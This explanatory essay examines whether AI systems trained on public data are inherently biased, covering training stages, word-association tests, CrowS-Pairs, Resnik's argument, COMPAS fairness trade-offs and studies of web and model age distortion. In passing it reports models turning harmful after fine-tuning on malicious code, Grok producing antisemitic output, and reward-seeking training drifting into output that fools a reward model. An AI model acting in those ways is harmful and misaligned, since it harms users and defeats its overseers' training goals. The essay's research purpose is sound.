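# Are AI systems trained on public data inherently biased? The evidence from language and vision models

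## What "inherently biased" can mean, and how models learn from public data

Chatbots, image generators and most other current AI systems learn from very large collections of text, images and audio, most of which come from the open web. People produced most of this material, and people hold prejudices, so many writers conclude that a system trained on it must be biased too. The British government takes this position in *AI Insights*, a guidance page on large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots), updated in March 2026. It calls bias in these models "fundamentally unavoidable" because they learn from human writing, which carries centuries of social bias.

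Algernon Austin, a senior research fellow at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, made the same case in *Is AI Born Biased?*, a Detroit News opinion piece that CounterPunch reprinted on 27 March 2026. Austin begins with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which produced antisemitic messages in the summer of 2025 after its developers reportedly changed its instructions. He argues that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek are "born biased", even without such interference. He cites the principle of "garbage in, garbage out" and says that a model that averages over what people have written is in effect stereotyping. He adds that the evidence suggests nobody can completely fix the problem.

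Both statements combine several claims. The guidance that calls bias unavoidable also lists ways to reduce it, and rates some of them "high" for effectiveness. That is consistent if "unavoidable" means that bias appears whenever nobody intervenes, but less so if it means that intervening is useless. Separating these claims requires some understanding of how models are made.

### From web pages to an assistant

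Developers first collect data, usually with programs that follow links and save the pages they reach, and then filter out what they consider junk. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on six language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, shows what happens next most clearly because the university released the training data and code along with the models.

Pre-training comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model receives stretches of text about 8,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and at each position has to predict the next token. It does so by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the following sum as small as possible:

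−Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

The sum is smaller when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. It doesn't measure truth or fairness. Four of the six K2 models were trained this way on 22 trillion tokens. About 10 trillion tokens of the pre-training data were synthetic (generated by machines), so "public data" now includes a lot of text that no person posted. The claim of inherent bias probably still applies to such models, since the models that generated the text had learned from human writing. A shorter stage, mid-training, continues the same prediction task on more carefully chosen text.

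The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes base models as indiscriminately reproducing the patterns in their data, including toxic ones.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on instructions paired with good answers. Then people or other AI systems compare answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they favour. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make answers with high predicted ratings more probable. A newer method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the model from the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model (*Large Language Models*, 2026). Developers also reward success on tasks that a program can check. The largest K2 model was trained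 this way in five areas, including search and scientific reasoning, none of which targets social bias.

Several steps can therefore add or remove group differences. The filter may drop some people's pages. The raters may mark down a way of speaking that was ordinary in the web text, or a stereotype that the base model had learned from that text.

### How a model learns that a nurse is "she"

Suppose somebody counts how many sentences in a collection of web text contain a given word together with "she" or "he". The numbers here are invented.

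| Word | Sentences with "she" | Sentences with "he" | Share with "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| engineer | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| patient | 500 | 500 | 50% |

Suppose a model has to continue "The nurse said that" with one of the two pronouns and has only these counts to go on. It does best by giving "she" a probability of 0.9, which makes its average penalty under the formula above about 0.33 per prediction (using natural logarithms). Giving each pronoun a probability of 0.5 would raise the average penalty to 0.69. Training pushes the model towards the uneven probabilities because they predict the text better.

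The output depends on how the developer uses these probabilities. If the system draws words in proportion to them, nine in ten nurses come out female, as in the training text. If it always picks the most probable word, every nurse comes out female and the output is more skewed than the data, which is a simple case of bias amplification. Google Translate used to give a real example. Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* reported in 2017 that the service translated the Turkish for "o is a doctor" as "he is a doctor" and the same sentence about a nurse as "she is a nurse".

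Researchers had long used word counts of this sort. *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* (2018) treats "nurse" as biased towards the female concept when its links to female and male words are significantly out of balance. Real models represent each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, instead of keeping a table of counts. Words that appear in similar surroundings get similar vectors.

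In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, showed how much of human prejudice such vectors pick up. They took an existing set called GloVe, which its developers had computed from 840 billion tokens of web text by counting which words occur within ten words of each other. They then imitated the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair one concept with another. In place of reaction times they used the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is higher the closer the vectors point in the same direction. For a word w and two sets of attribute words A and B (pleasant and unpleasant ones, say), the association is

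s(w) = average cos(w, a) over A − average cos(w, b) over B

and the effect size d is the gap between the average s of two groups of target words, divided by the standard deviation of s over all of them. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. Flowers came out as more pleasant than insects with a d of 1.50, against 1.35 in people. European American names came out as more pleasant than African American ones (1.41, against 1.17), and male names were closer to career than to family words when compared with female names (1.81, against 0.72). Every human association that the three researchers tested reappeared. They warned against comparing the sizes directly, since the "subjects" of their experiment were words.

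Caliskan and colleagues also found that, across 50 occupations, the strength of a word's link to female terms correlated at 0.90 with the share of women who held that job in the United States in 2015. Part of what the vectors had absorbed was an accurate picture of the labour market. For this reason, they used "bias" neutrally for any prior information, "stereotyped" for information from parts of culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and "prejudiced" for actions based on that information. Narayanan had introduced the 2016 draft in Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, where he called the finding inevitable "in a morally neutral sense". He recommended leaving a system's picture of language alone and changing how the system acts on it. The draft's title included the word "necessarily", which was dropped from the published title.

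The other founding text, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), argued that a very large sample of the internet is still a narrow sample of humanity. OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2 (2019) from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that between 8.8% and 15% were women or girls. Filtering narrowed the sample further. For GPT-3, OpenAI kept the web pages that most resembled the Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia and a collection of books. Another widely used corpus excluded every page containing any of about 400 listed words, most of them sexual, which was bound to remove some of what gay and transgender people write for one another.

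Bender and colleagues inferred from who writes and what the filters delete that dominant views, including white supremacist and misogynistic ones, are overrepresented in the training data relative to the population. They did not count the views themselves. Gebru still holds this position, and told Democracy Now! in August 2026 that the internet "represents hegemonic views". But the 2021 paper attributes the problem to "current practice" and recommends choosing and documenting data more carefully and collecting less of it. I think people who cite it as proof that bias is inherent are claiming more than it argues.

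### Four things that go by the name of bias

The British guidance defines bias as systematically favouring certain groups, perspectives or outcomes. At least four findings fit that definition, and researchers test for them in different ways.

Skewed associations are links like the one between "nurse" and "she". Unequal treatment of identical cases means responding differently when only a sign of group membership changes, as when a system rates the same text more harshly because the author seems to be black. Unequal error rates are differences in accuracy between groups. Speech recognition, for example, often makes more mistakes with black speakers, whatever associations it has learned about them. Political or cultural slant means favouring some views or ways of life, such as Western ones, over others, though it is often unclear what a neutral answer would be.

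A system can have one of these without the others. A model may associate nurses with women and still give identical job applications the same score. Fairness measures can also conflict. If one group of 100 applicants has 60 qualified people and another group of 100 has 40, a system that never makes a mistake selects 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. Its error rates are equal, at zero, but its selection rates differ. Whether to call it biased depends on which measure one thinks matters in hiring.

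Bias can cause allocational or representational harm. Allocational harm comes from an unequal share of jobs, loans, medical care or other goods. Representational harm comes from demeaning, stereotyped or missing depictions of a group, and can occur without any decision about a person. For example, no one lost a job when the Turkish nurse became "she" in translation, but someone might if an employer's screening software relied on the same association.

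### The sentence-pair score

The most common measure of skewed associations in language models comes from *CrowS-Pairs*, by Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020). They paid American crowd workers to write pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, and kept 1,508 pairs covering nine categories, including race and disability. One sentence describes a discovery as something "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and its partner replaces "female" with "male".

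The researchers then computed the probability a model assigns to the words that the two sentences share, given the word that differs. If the shared words are even slightly more probable with "female", the pair counts as a preference for the stereotype. The score is the percentage of pairs that show this preference, and 50% means no preference overall. BERT, a Google model from 2018, scored 60.5%, or roughly 912 pairs, compared with 754 for a score of 50%. Two later models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, scored 64.1% and 67.0%.

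Those models fill in blanks, whereas chatbots process text from left to right. For these newer models, *MASCRDM* (2026) adds up the log-probability of every token given the tokens before it, and counts the sentence with the higher total as preferred. The total includes the group word itself, so a name can lower its sentence's total just by being rare. Nangia and colleagues designed their version to avoid this effect.

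*WarBias* (2026), a test about displaced people and veterans, describes a score of 50% as aggregate balance. A model could reach it with strong stereotypes about some groups and reversed ones about others, so the score doesn't show that the model is unbiased. Scores on one test also don't predict scores on another very well. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had a stereotype score of 0.156 on one task and 0.910 on another, on a scale from 0 to 1.

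### Three readings of "inherently"

The word "inherently" can make any of these claims:

- (a) Bias appears by default. A model trained on public data will show it unless somebody does something about it.
- (b) No known method removes it.
- (c) No possible system of this kind could be free of it.

If (c) is true, then so is (b), but (a) supports neither. Austin's phrase "born biased" expresses (a), and his remark about fixing the problem expresses (b) or perhaps (c). The British guidance is worded as (c), but its list of remedies would suit someone who believed only (a). The 2017 word associations are evidence for (a), though people often quote them as if they proved (c).

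Evidence against (a) would be a series of base models, trained on ordinary web data with no special precautions, that show no consistent group differences. One good score on one test would not be enough, given how little the tests agree. It is also possible that the base model is even-handed and later training makes the assistant biased, in which case the public data would not be the source of the bias. Tests of finished chatbots cannot detect this. Researchers would need the model as it stood after each stage of training, which few developers publish.

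A single method would refute (b) if it eliminated the difference and the result held on tests its developers had not tuned it for, including tests that use indirect cues instead of naming a group. The model must also remain useful, since refusing every question about people would eliminate measurable bias too. Reducing the difference would not refute (b). The British guidance mentions that further training on as few as 30,000 examples from underrepresented groups can lower bias scores significantly, which is consistent with (b). Whether (b) is true also depends on the date and the kind of bias. It may have been true of hiring decisions in 2021 and false of them now, and still be true of cultural slant.

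Claim (c) needs an argument from the nature of the systems, because no number of biased examples can establish it. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) offers such an argument for language models as currently designed. If "bias" is used in the neutral sense, where any learned expectation counts, (c) is true but uninteresting, since a system without bias would have learned nothing. If bias means a systematic difference in how a model represents or treats groups or viewpoints, (c) is a strong claim that one unbiased system would refute. But nobody can test a system on every group and every question, so a critic of (c) will usually do better to look for a false premise in the argument.

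## Theoretical arguments that bias cannot be avoided

Claim (c), that no system of this kind could be free of bias, depends on a premise about how the systems work. Resnik, a linguist at the University of Maryland, has made the fullest argument of this sort for language models, in a position paper meant to provoke debate. He circulated it in June 2024 and published it in *Computational Linguistics* in September 2025. It covers only harmful bias in language models "as they are currently conceived".

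### From matching text to absorbing prejudice

The argument starts from the training objective. A language can be treated as a probability distribution over strings of words, in which some strings are common and most never occur. A language model is another such distribution, and developers want it to lie as close to the real one as possible. The usual measure of the distance is the relative entropy, or KL divergence:

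D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / Q(w)]

D is zero only when P and Q are identical. Nobody knows the true distribution P, so developers take a very large sample of human text and minimise the prediction penalty described earlier. That penalty differs from D only by an amount that does not depend on the model, so lowering the penalty also lowers D.

Resnik argues that what people write depends on things the text doesn't display, such as grammar, knowledge of the physical world, beliefs and attitudes. A model need not reproduce these causes exactly, but he thinks it would be "shocking" if one that predicts text so well had not captured important parts of them. Models generalise through indirect links. *Les Misérables* and Thermopylae rarely appear in the same passage, but "outnumbered" often appears near each of them, so a model can connect the two doomed stands without having seen them together.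 Prejudice also shapes what people write, and a model picks it up the same way it picks up grammar. If this is right, a model could still learn a stereotype after every sentence stating it had been deleted from the training data.

The last step is about sorting good patterns from bad ones. Resnik offers three statements, all statistically true of American nurses today:

- Nurses are healthcare workers.
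- Nurses probably wear blue at work.
- Nurses probably wear a dress on formal occasions.

The statement about healthcare is true by definition. The one about blue clothing happens to be true, and nobody objects to using it. The one about dresses also happens to be true, but a party guest who meets a man in a suit and a woman in a dress would be wrong to guess from their clothes that she is the likelier nurse. In the text, all three appear as words that occur together more often than chance would predict. The training objective rewards the model for learning each pattern to the extent that it helps prediction, and has no term for whether the pattern is fair to use. Resnik concludes that the models "have no basis for distinguishing" the three.

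The argument depends on this step, which is weaker than the others. The training objective has no term for the distinction, but the training text does contain it. That text includes dictionaries, people writing "male nurse" without any sense of contradiction, and complaints from surgeons mistaken for nurses. A model that predicts all of this well has probably learned something about the distinction. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, raised the same doubt in a short note on the preprint, saying that the premise was "not so clear" to him.

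Resnik accepts that a model can describe the difference, and can even answer direct questions without bias. But he argues that such answers don't show what the model relies on elsewhere, citing models that describe African Americans favourably but show prejudice against their dialect. This is a fair warning about tests that only ask direct questions. It also makes this step of the argument an empirical question about how far the distinctions a model has learned govern the rest of its behaviour.

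### Why he thinks preference training cannot repair it

Developers try to correct a base model by training it on human ratings, but Resnik gives several reasons to expect little from this. The raters are few, and their instructions are vague. Some were told to mark "abusive, threatening, or offensive language", although words that offend in public may be ordinary among members of a marginalised group. The training therefore replaces the biases of an enormous number of writers with those of a small number of raters. Norms also change over time, as with the stigma Americans attached to wearing glasses in the 1930s, and they can change faster than developers release new models. Americans changed their minds about handshakes within weeks in 2020, while new models typically come out months apart.

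His most technical reason is the penalty for moving far from the original model. If training pursued high ratings alone, the model could drift into gibberish that happens to fool the reward model. Developers therefore usually maximise something like

average reward − β · D(new model ‖ original model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The knowledge that makes the model useful and the associations that make it biased came from the same pre-training, and the penalty protects both.

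In the nurse example from the previous section, the original model gives "she" a probability of 0.9 and "he" 0.1. The exact solution of the problem above multiplies each probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales, so the two pronouns become equally likely if "he" earns about 2.2β more reward than "she" (β times the logarithm of 9). The penalty makes the correction harder but doesn't rule it out. If the raters have no preference between the pronouns, however, the probabilities don't change, so in this idealised form preference training can correct only the biases that raters notice.

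In practice, training a model to change one behavior can change others. Resnik compares this to squeezing a balloon, which moves the air somewhere else. He cites a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write malicious code and found that they then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects, such as suggesting that someone tired of her husband hire a hitman. To Resnik, this shows how little anyone knows about where a change will spread. The result could also encourage people who want to reduce bias, since a narrow correction might spread widely too.

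### Two formulas for bias

The paper also gives a mathematical definition. Resnik treats anything that can be biased as a function f that turns an input a into an output o, with internal parameters X. His general measure is

B = 1 / D( P(o | a; X) ‖ P(o; X) )

which compares what f does given this input with what it does when the input is ignored. A judge who hands every defendant the same sentence has a divergence of zero, and so an infinite bias. The measure captures prejudgment, and he means it neutrally. (It would also make a fair lottery infinitely biased.)

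For harmful bias he proposes

B_h = 1 / D( P(o | r_f(a); X) ‖ P(o | r_n(a); X) )

Here r_f(a) is the representation of the input that the function uses, and r_n(a) is the same representation without any information that it would be wrong to use, such as race. He describes harmful bias in words as the extent to which the output arises from unacceptable uses of information. But the formula measures the opposite, as three hypothetical lenders show. Each would have a 60% chance of approving a particular applicant if it did not know her race.

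| Approval when race is known | Divergence D | Harmful bias, 1/D |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | infinite |
| 50% | 0.020 | 49 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 1.8 |

The lender that ignores race gets an infinite score, and the one that penalises the applicant most heavily gets the lowest. Using the divergence instead of its inverse would rank the lenders in the order the author describes. The inverse appears in both the accepted preprint and the published article, so it isn't a typesetting error. It may have carried over from the general formula, where it makes sense.

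His main argument doesn't need the formula. He says that the definitions are not meant to be definitive and that nothing depends on a particular account of harm, and he uses neither formula in the later steps. Anyone who wants to measure harmful bias this way should leave out the inverse.

### Objections and replies

At the end of the paper, Resnik answers several objections from reviewers and colleagues. He concedes one of them, that he has not proved that models fail to encode the relevant distinctions. He mentions a 2023 proof by Bouyamourn that language models must hallucinate under plausible assumptions, and conjectures that it could be adapted to harmful bias. Until then, he asks critics for a convincing counter-argument or for evidence beyond the model's answers to questions. He adds that tests should not settle the matter without some understanding of the model's internal mechanism.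 This is a lot to ask of critics, since the burden of proof normally falls on the person who claims that something is inevitable.

A commenter on the linguistics blog Language Log raised a different problem in response to *Stochastic parrots extended* (June 2024), a post about the preprint. If most nurses are women, the commenter asked, why is it wrong to think a given woman is more likely than a man to be a nurse? Resnik replied that he was still thinking about the question, but gave the example of a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's group defaults more often. The bank estimates her chance of default from her membership of the group G alone, Pr(default | G), when it could have used everything it knows about her, Pr(default | G, A, B, C). On his account, the bank is wrong to treat G as the only thing that matters. Another commenter, Jarek Weckwerth, replied that a good lending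 system would have learned from the other factors as well. His point limits Resnik's argument, because a language model also conditions on everything in its prompt. It has to rely on the group average mainly when the prompt contains little else.

Resnik answers the objection that people are biased too by saying that nobody would excuse a colleague's racism because the colleague was productive, and that designs are easier to change than societies. People also know roughly what to expect from one another. Many black American parents, for example, have "the Talk" with their children about dealing with the police, but people have no comparable experience with language models. These are good reasons to care about bias in models, but an employer choosing between a biased manager and a biased program would still need a test of both on the same cases.

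He concedes more on real-world harm. After searching the literature and asking experts, he found it "surprisingly difficult" to find any systematic studies of harm that language models had caused outside the laboratory. Even the dialect research he relies on used hypothetical decisions. He replies that evidence of potential harm is enough to delay a new drug, and that American shops won't sell a toaster oven without a safety label. This argument supports caution but doesn't establish how large the harm is.

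The last objection is that Resnik's assumptions may no longer hold. He lists three: that one body of text produces one general-purpose model for every use, that this text is a vast and mostly unselected sample of human writing, and that the model learns only from text. By 2026 all three looked less secure. For instance, much of the K2 models' training data was synthetic, and many models now learn from images and from tasks that a program checks. Resnik accepts that his conclusion could change if the assumptions do. But their failure would not show that bias disappears, since images from the web also carry stereotypes.

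The argument gives good support to reading (a), that bias appears by default. It supports (b), that no known method removes bias, if one accepts the disputed step about sorting, and (c) only for models trained on nothing but the distribution of human text. Resnik rejects any wider version, writing that systems which learn from human language need not perpetuate its prejudices. He suggests that designers build in the stable meanings of words, such as that of "nurse", which does not include gender. In a University of Maryland interview, *To Make Better AI, Stop Tackling Problems ‘Whack-a-Mole’-Style, UMD Researcher Says* (2025), he said that nothing requires the models to start from "such a blank slate", though he thought the money invested in the present approach made fundamental change unlikely. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) cites his claim but still proposes a method for eliminating bias while the model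 generates text.

The argument also concerns only skewed associations inside the model, so it does not show that unequal treatment of identical cases is unavoidable.

### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness criteria

A separate line of argument does reach something like (c), and it has nothing to do with language. It grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The program works from 137 questions, none of which asks about race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, followed their records for two years, and reported in *Machine Bias* that the program was biased against black defendants. The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* give these rates, where "flagged" means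 a medium or high risk score:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge on the two middle rows, which give the false positive and false negative rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be flagged as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe defended itself with the bottom row, which shows that flagged defendants reoffended at roughly the same rate in both groups, a property called predictive parity. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also rejected the charge in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), arguing that the right test is calibration, meaning that people with the same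 score reoffend equally often whatever their race, and that COMPAS passes it.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these findings were compatible and that some conflict between them was unavoidable. Let p be a group's base rate (the share who reoffend), PPV the share of flags that are right, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then simple counting gives

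FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a test has the same positive predictive value (the share of its flags that are correct) and the same false negative rate for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates must differ, unless it makes no false positives. For example, suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 20%, and a test catches 80% of the true cases in each group and is right in 80% of its flags. It wrongly flags 100 of the 500 people in the first group who are not true cases (20%), and 40 of the 800 in the second (5%).

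| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| True cases flagged (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| All flags (80% of them right) | 500 | 200 |
| False flags | 100 | 40 |
| People who are not true cases | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Innocent members of group 1 are four times as likely as those in the other group to be flagged. The example involves no prejudice, since the base rates are correct by assumption and the test is equally sensitive and equally trustworthy in both groups. The gap comes from requiring several kinds of equality at once when the groups' base rates differ.

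The false positive rates can be made equal, but then the test must either miss more true cases in one group or have flags that are more reliable in one group than in the other. To bring group 1's rate down to 5% while keeping 80% of its flags correct, the test can raise only 25 false flags and 100 correct ones, so it would miss 400 of the 500 true cases. If it still catches 80% of the true cases, with 25 false flags, 94% of its flags in group 1 will be correct, against 80% in group 2. Chouldechova found the same tradeoff in the COMPAS data. Giving black defendants the same false positive rate and flag reliability as white defendants would mean missing about 70% of the black defendants who were arrested again. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let the reliability of the flags differ.

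The choice matters to defendants. If a flag added a year to a sentence, then at the rates above, among defendants who would not have been arrested again, black defendants would serve on average about 11 weeks more than white defendants. Among people who were not arrested again, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

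The data may still reflect prejudice that the theorem cannot reveal. COMPAS researchers count arrests, but many offenders are never arrested. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group than from another, the measured base rates are distorted, and a program could satisfy every criterion when tested on arrest data and still be unfair.

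Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that doesn't require a cut-off. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who turn out to be true cases, and equal average scores across groups for those who don't. A scoring method can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. A method that comes close to satisfying all three must be close to one of these two exceptions. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including by a panel of people.

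The impossibility of meeting all the fairness criteria at once is a real result, but it is an odd one to cite against systems trained on public data, because it would apply equally to a program trained on perfect records or to a judge working without a program. Each criterion can still be met on its own. Whoever decides which criterion matters for bail or lending can therefore ask a developer to meet it, and can fairly call the system biased if it doesn't.

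### General-purpose models

These theorems assume one decision, two known groups and an outcome that someone can check. But the same chatbot may rank job applicants and draft condolence letters. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) examined each of the standard fairness criteria and argued that none carries over to such a system as a whole.

The simplest fairness criterion is that a model should not see the sensitive attribute. A lender can delete the "gender" column from its data, but text doesn't keep such information in a separate column. One paper gives the example of a text about Alice, whose childhood in Portugal made a trip to South America easy for her. Replacing "Portugal" with "a country" would remove the hint that she went to Brazil. Models can also infer a writer's age, location and gender from ordinary posts, so removing explicit mentions would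 not be enough.

Equal error rates can only be measured on a defined population, and web text does not define one. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with two values each produce 1,024 combined groups, which must be compared for every use and every country. A correction that suits one use may also be wrong for another. A bank's system should ignore gender, but a doctor's may need to know whether the patient could be pregnant. Anthis and colleagues conclude that removing all information that is sensitive in some context would leave a model with little to use.

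A system can also be unfair even when each model in it is fair. Suppose two screening models each pass 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and an employer interviews only those who pass both. If the models pass the same 50 men but no woman passes both, the employer interviews 50 men and no women.

Despite its title, the paper contains no theorem of its own. Anthis and colleagues say that they did not develop their claims mathematically, that new criteria designed for general-purpose systems might avoid the difficulties, and that nobody has worked out how far a real system could satisfy the existing criteria. They recommend testing models in particular uses, where they think progress is possible. They also suggest that a model might one day follow a general instruction to apply whatever standard of fairness the context requires. They make a good case against certifying a model as fair for all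 purposes, but an employer assessing one hiring system doesn't need such a certificate.

### Newer arguments

*A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (May 2026), modelled on a theorem about databases, conjectures that a model cannot always be correct, strictly unbiased and decisively useful when a prompt asks for one answer but doesn't contain enough information to determine it. For example, a request for a picture of "a nurse" doesn't specify a man or a woman. The model has to choose by some criterion, and in this argument any criterion that the prompt doesn't supply counts as bias. The model can avoid this by asking what the user wants, though that makes it less useful. If bias is defined as a systematic difference, however, it seems that a model could be decisive without favouring either sex by drawing men and women at random, in equal numbers over many requests. Some people would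 object that most nurses are women, and the disagreement would then be about which proportion is right.

Most language models process each token using only the tokens before it. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) presents theorems to support its claim that such a model cannot avoid being affected by the order of its input, for example by giving extra weight to what came first, unless this design is abandoned or the amount of computation grows factorially. Ten CVs can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, so averaging over every order is impractical. These order effects are cognitive biases and don't in themselves disadvantage any social group. They could if an employer always listed applicants in an order that correlated with group membership, but shuffling the list would prevent this.

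In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) object to the question of whether models are biased. They argue that bias is a deviation from a standard, and that there is no such standard when people use a language model for general conversation or writing. They cite a review by Ghosh and Wilson in which 82% of 189 papers on bias in AI gave no working definition of the word. In their view, every model writes from a position built up in layers by its training text, raters, developers and users, and it is more useful to ask what that position is and who is responsible for it. They consider an unbiased model an incoherent aim, which is a stronger claim than calling it unattainable. Their argument fits political and cultural slant well, since a neutral answer is often hard to define. It has less force for decisions about jobs, loans or bail, where they accept that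 a law or a protected attribute can provide an external standard.

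## Studies of training data and training stages: where bias enters

Measuring bias requires a standard to compare against, which exists for only a few traits. Age is one of them. Researchers can check stereotypes about the ages of working men and women against census data, but they have no such record for warmth or competence. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) uses age to test whether the internet represents the world accurately, as the common defence that a model only mirrors society assumes.

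### Is the web a mirror?

The researchers started from 3,495 English words for kinds of people, from "physicist" to "neighbour". For each word, they collected the top 100 Google Images results in August 2020 for the word alone and for the word with "female" or "male" in front of it, which gave 657,035 images with faces. Three paid judges assigned each face a sex and one of seven age bands. In searches for the word alone, they placed women 0.37 of a band younger than men. The bands differ in width (one runs from 25 to 34 and the next from 35 to 54), so this gap doesn't convert exactly into years.

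Celebrities' exact ages can be calculated from birth dates and dated photographs rather than guessed. In about 450,000 photographs from the film database IMDb, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men. The gap was 5.35 years in Google's pictures of celebrities and 3.27 years on Wikipedia. The full collection, which also included some YouTube material, contained nearly 1.4 million images and videos, and women were younger on average in every source.

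Several of these sources are collections that developers use to train vision models, so the study is also an audit of training data. In WIT, which pairs Wikipedia's images with their text, women appeared 0.71 of an age band younger than men, nearly twice the gap in Google's results. In UTK, a set of more than 20,000 faces from across the web, they were 5.12 years younger. CelebV-HQ, a set of celebrity faces from YouTube, labels 33% of the women and 20% of the men "young". Older women are therefore scarcer than older men in the data these models learn faces from. Software estimated many of the ages in the face sets, so they are weaker evidence than the birth dates.

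Guilbeault and colleagues found no clear age gap between women and men in the American workforce in any year since 2009. Official figures give age by sex for only five broad industries, so comparison by industry is coarse. Still, women in sales, production and services were older than the men in every census year examined, but younger in Google's pictures.

Whether web data is accurate depends on what it is meant to represent. If film studios cast young women opposite older men, IMDb's photographs accurately record the film industry but misrepresent the country. Accuracy also varies by trait. The word vectors that Caliskan and colleagues tested in 2017 closely tracked women's share of 50 occupations. Similar vectors also link women with youth, which the workforce figures do not support.

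That last finding comes from the text half of the study. The researchers wrote sets of sentences about women and men ("she is a girl", "his hobbies are very masculine") and about young and old people. They then measured how close each of the 3,495 words lay to each set in the internal representations of GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model. Words more closely associated with men also tended to be more closely associated with old age, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models, with training data from between 2013 and 2023, gave similar results. The measure ranks words relative to one another, so it doesn't give the age gap between women and men in years.

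The team also tested how image search results affect people. In November 2023, 459 Americans estimated the average age of people in 22 occupations. Some first searched for pictures of people in each job, while a control group searched for unrelated things like apples and guitars. Participants who had picked an image of a woman guessed 5.46 years lower than those who had picked a man. This figure overstates the effect of searching, since participants chose their own images and may have already held the belief. In the control group, those who thought of a job as mostly female estimated its workers to be 2.15 years younger. Looking at images widened that gap by 0.84 years, which is the better estimate of Google's effect.

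Finally, the researchers had ChatGPT (the GPT-4o mini model, in June 2024) write nearly 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations, using male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. On average, the women in these CVs were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less experience. When ChatGPT scored the CVs out of 100, older applicants scored higher, and each year of age added about 0.04 of a point more to a man's score than to a woman's, or about one point over 25 years. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men.

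The scores are not a clean test of discrimination because these CVs were not identical. Audits that change only the name provide a clean test, and in some of them the earlier hiring gaps have reversed. The ages in the CVs are better evidence because the model had to make them up. But OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o mini's training data or its intermediate versions, so outsiders can't tell whether the 1.6-year age gap came from web text or from something the company did later.

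### How early a model learns a stereotype

The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints, copies of a model saved throughout training, for its OLMo 2 language models, and the research group EleutherAI does the same for its older Pythia models. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints from these and related models.

The researchers used two tests of stereotype association: a revised CrowS-Pairs, with 1,677 sentence pairs, and StereoSet, which works similarly, with pairs such as "The chess player was Asian" and "The chess player was Hispanic". For both, they compared log-probabilities per byte to correct for length. The CrowS-Pairs scores below are for the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has about a billion parameters.

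| Sentence pairs about | Untrained | 7% of pre-training | End of pre-training | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 46.1% | 58.1% | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| Gender | 56.9% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.6% |
| Race | 52.6% | 58.5% | 59.4% | 56.3% |
| Nationality | 38.4% | 50.9% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| Religion | 20.7% | 43.2% | 43.2% | 44.1% |

Nearly all of the rise came in the first 130,000 of 1.9 million training steps. The overall score had reached 58.4% by step 40,000, about 2% of the way through. During the same period, the model improved fastest at predicting the last word of a passage, so it learned stereotypes along with basic English.

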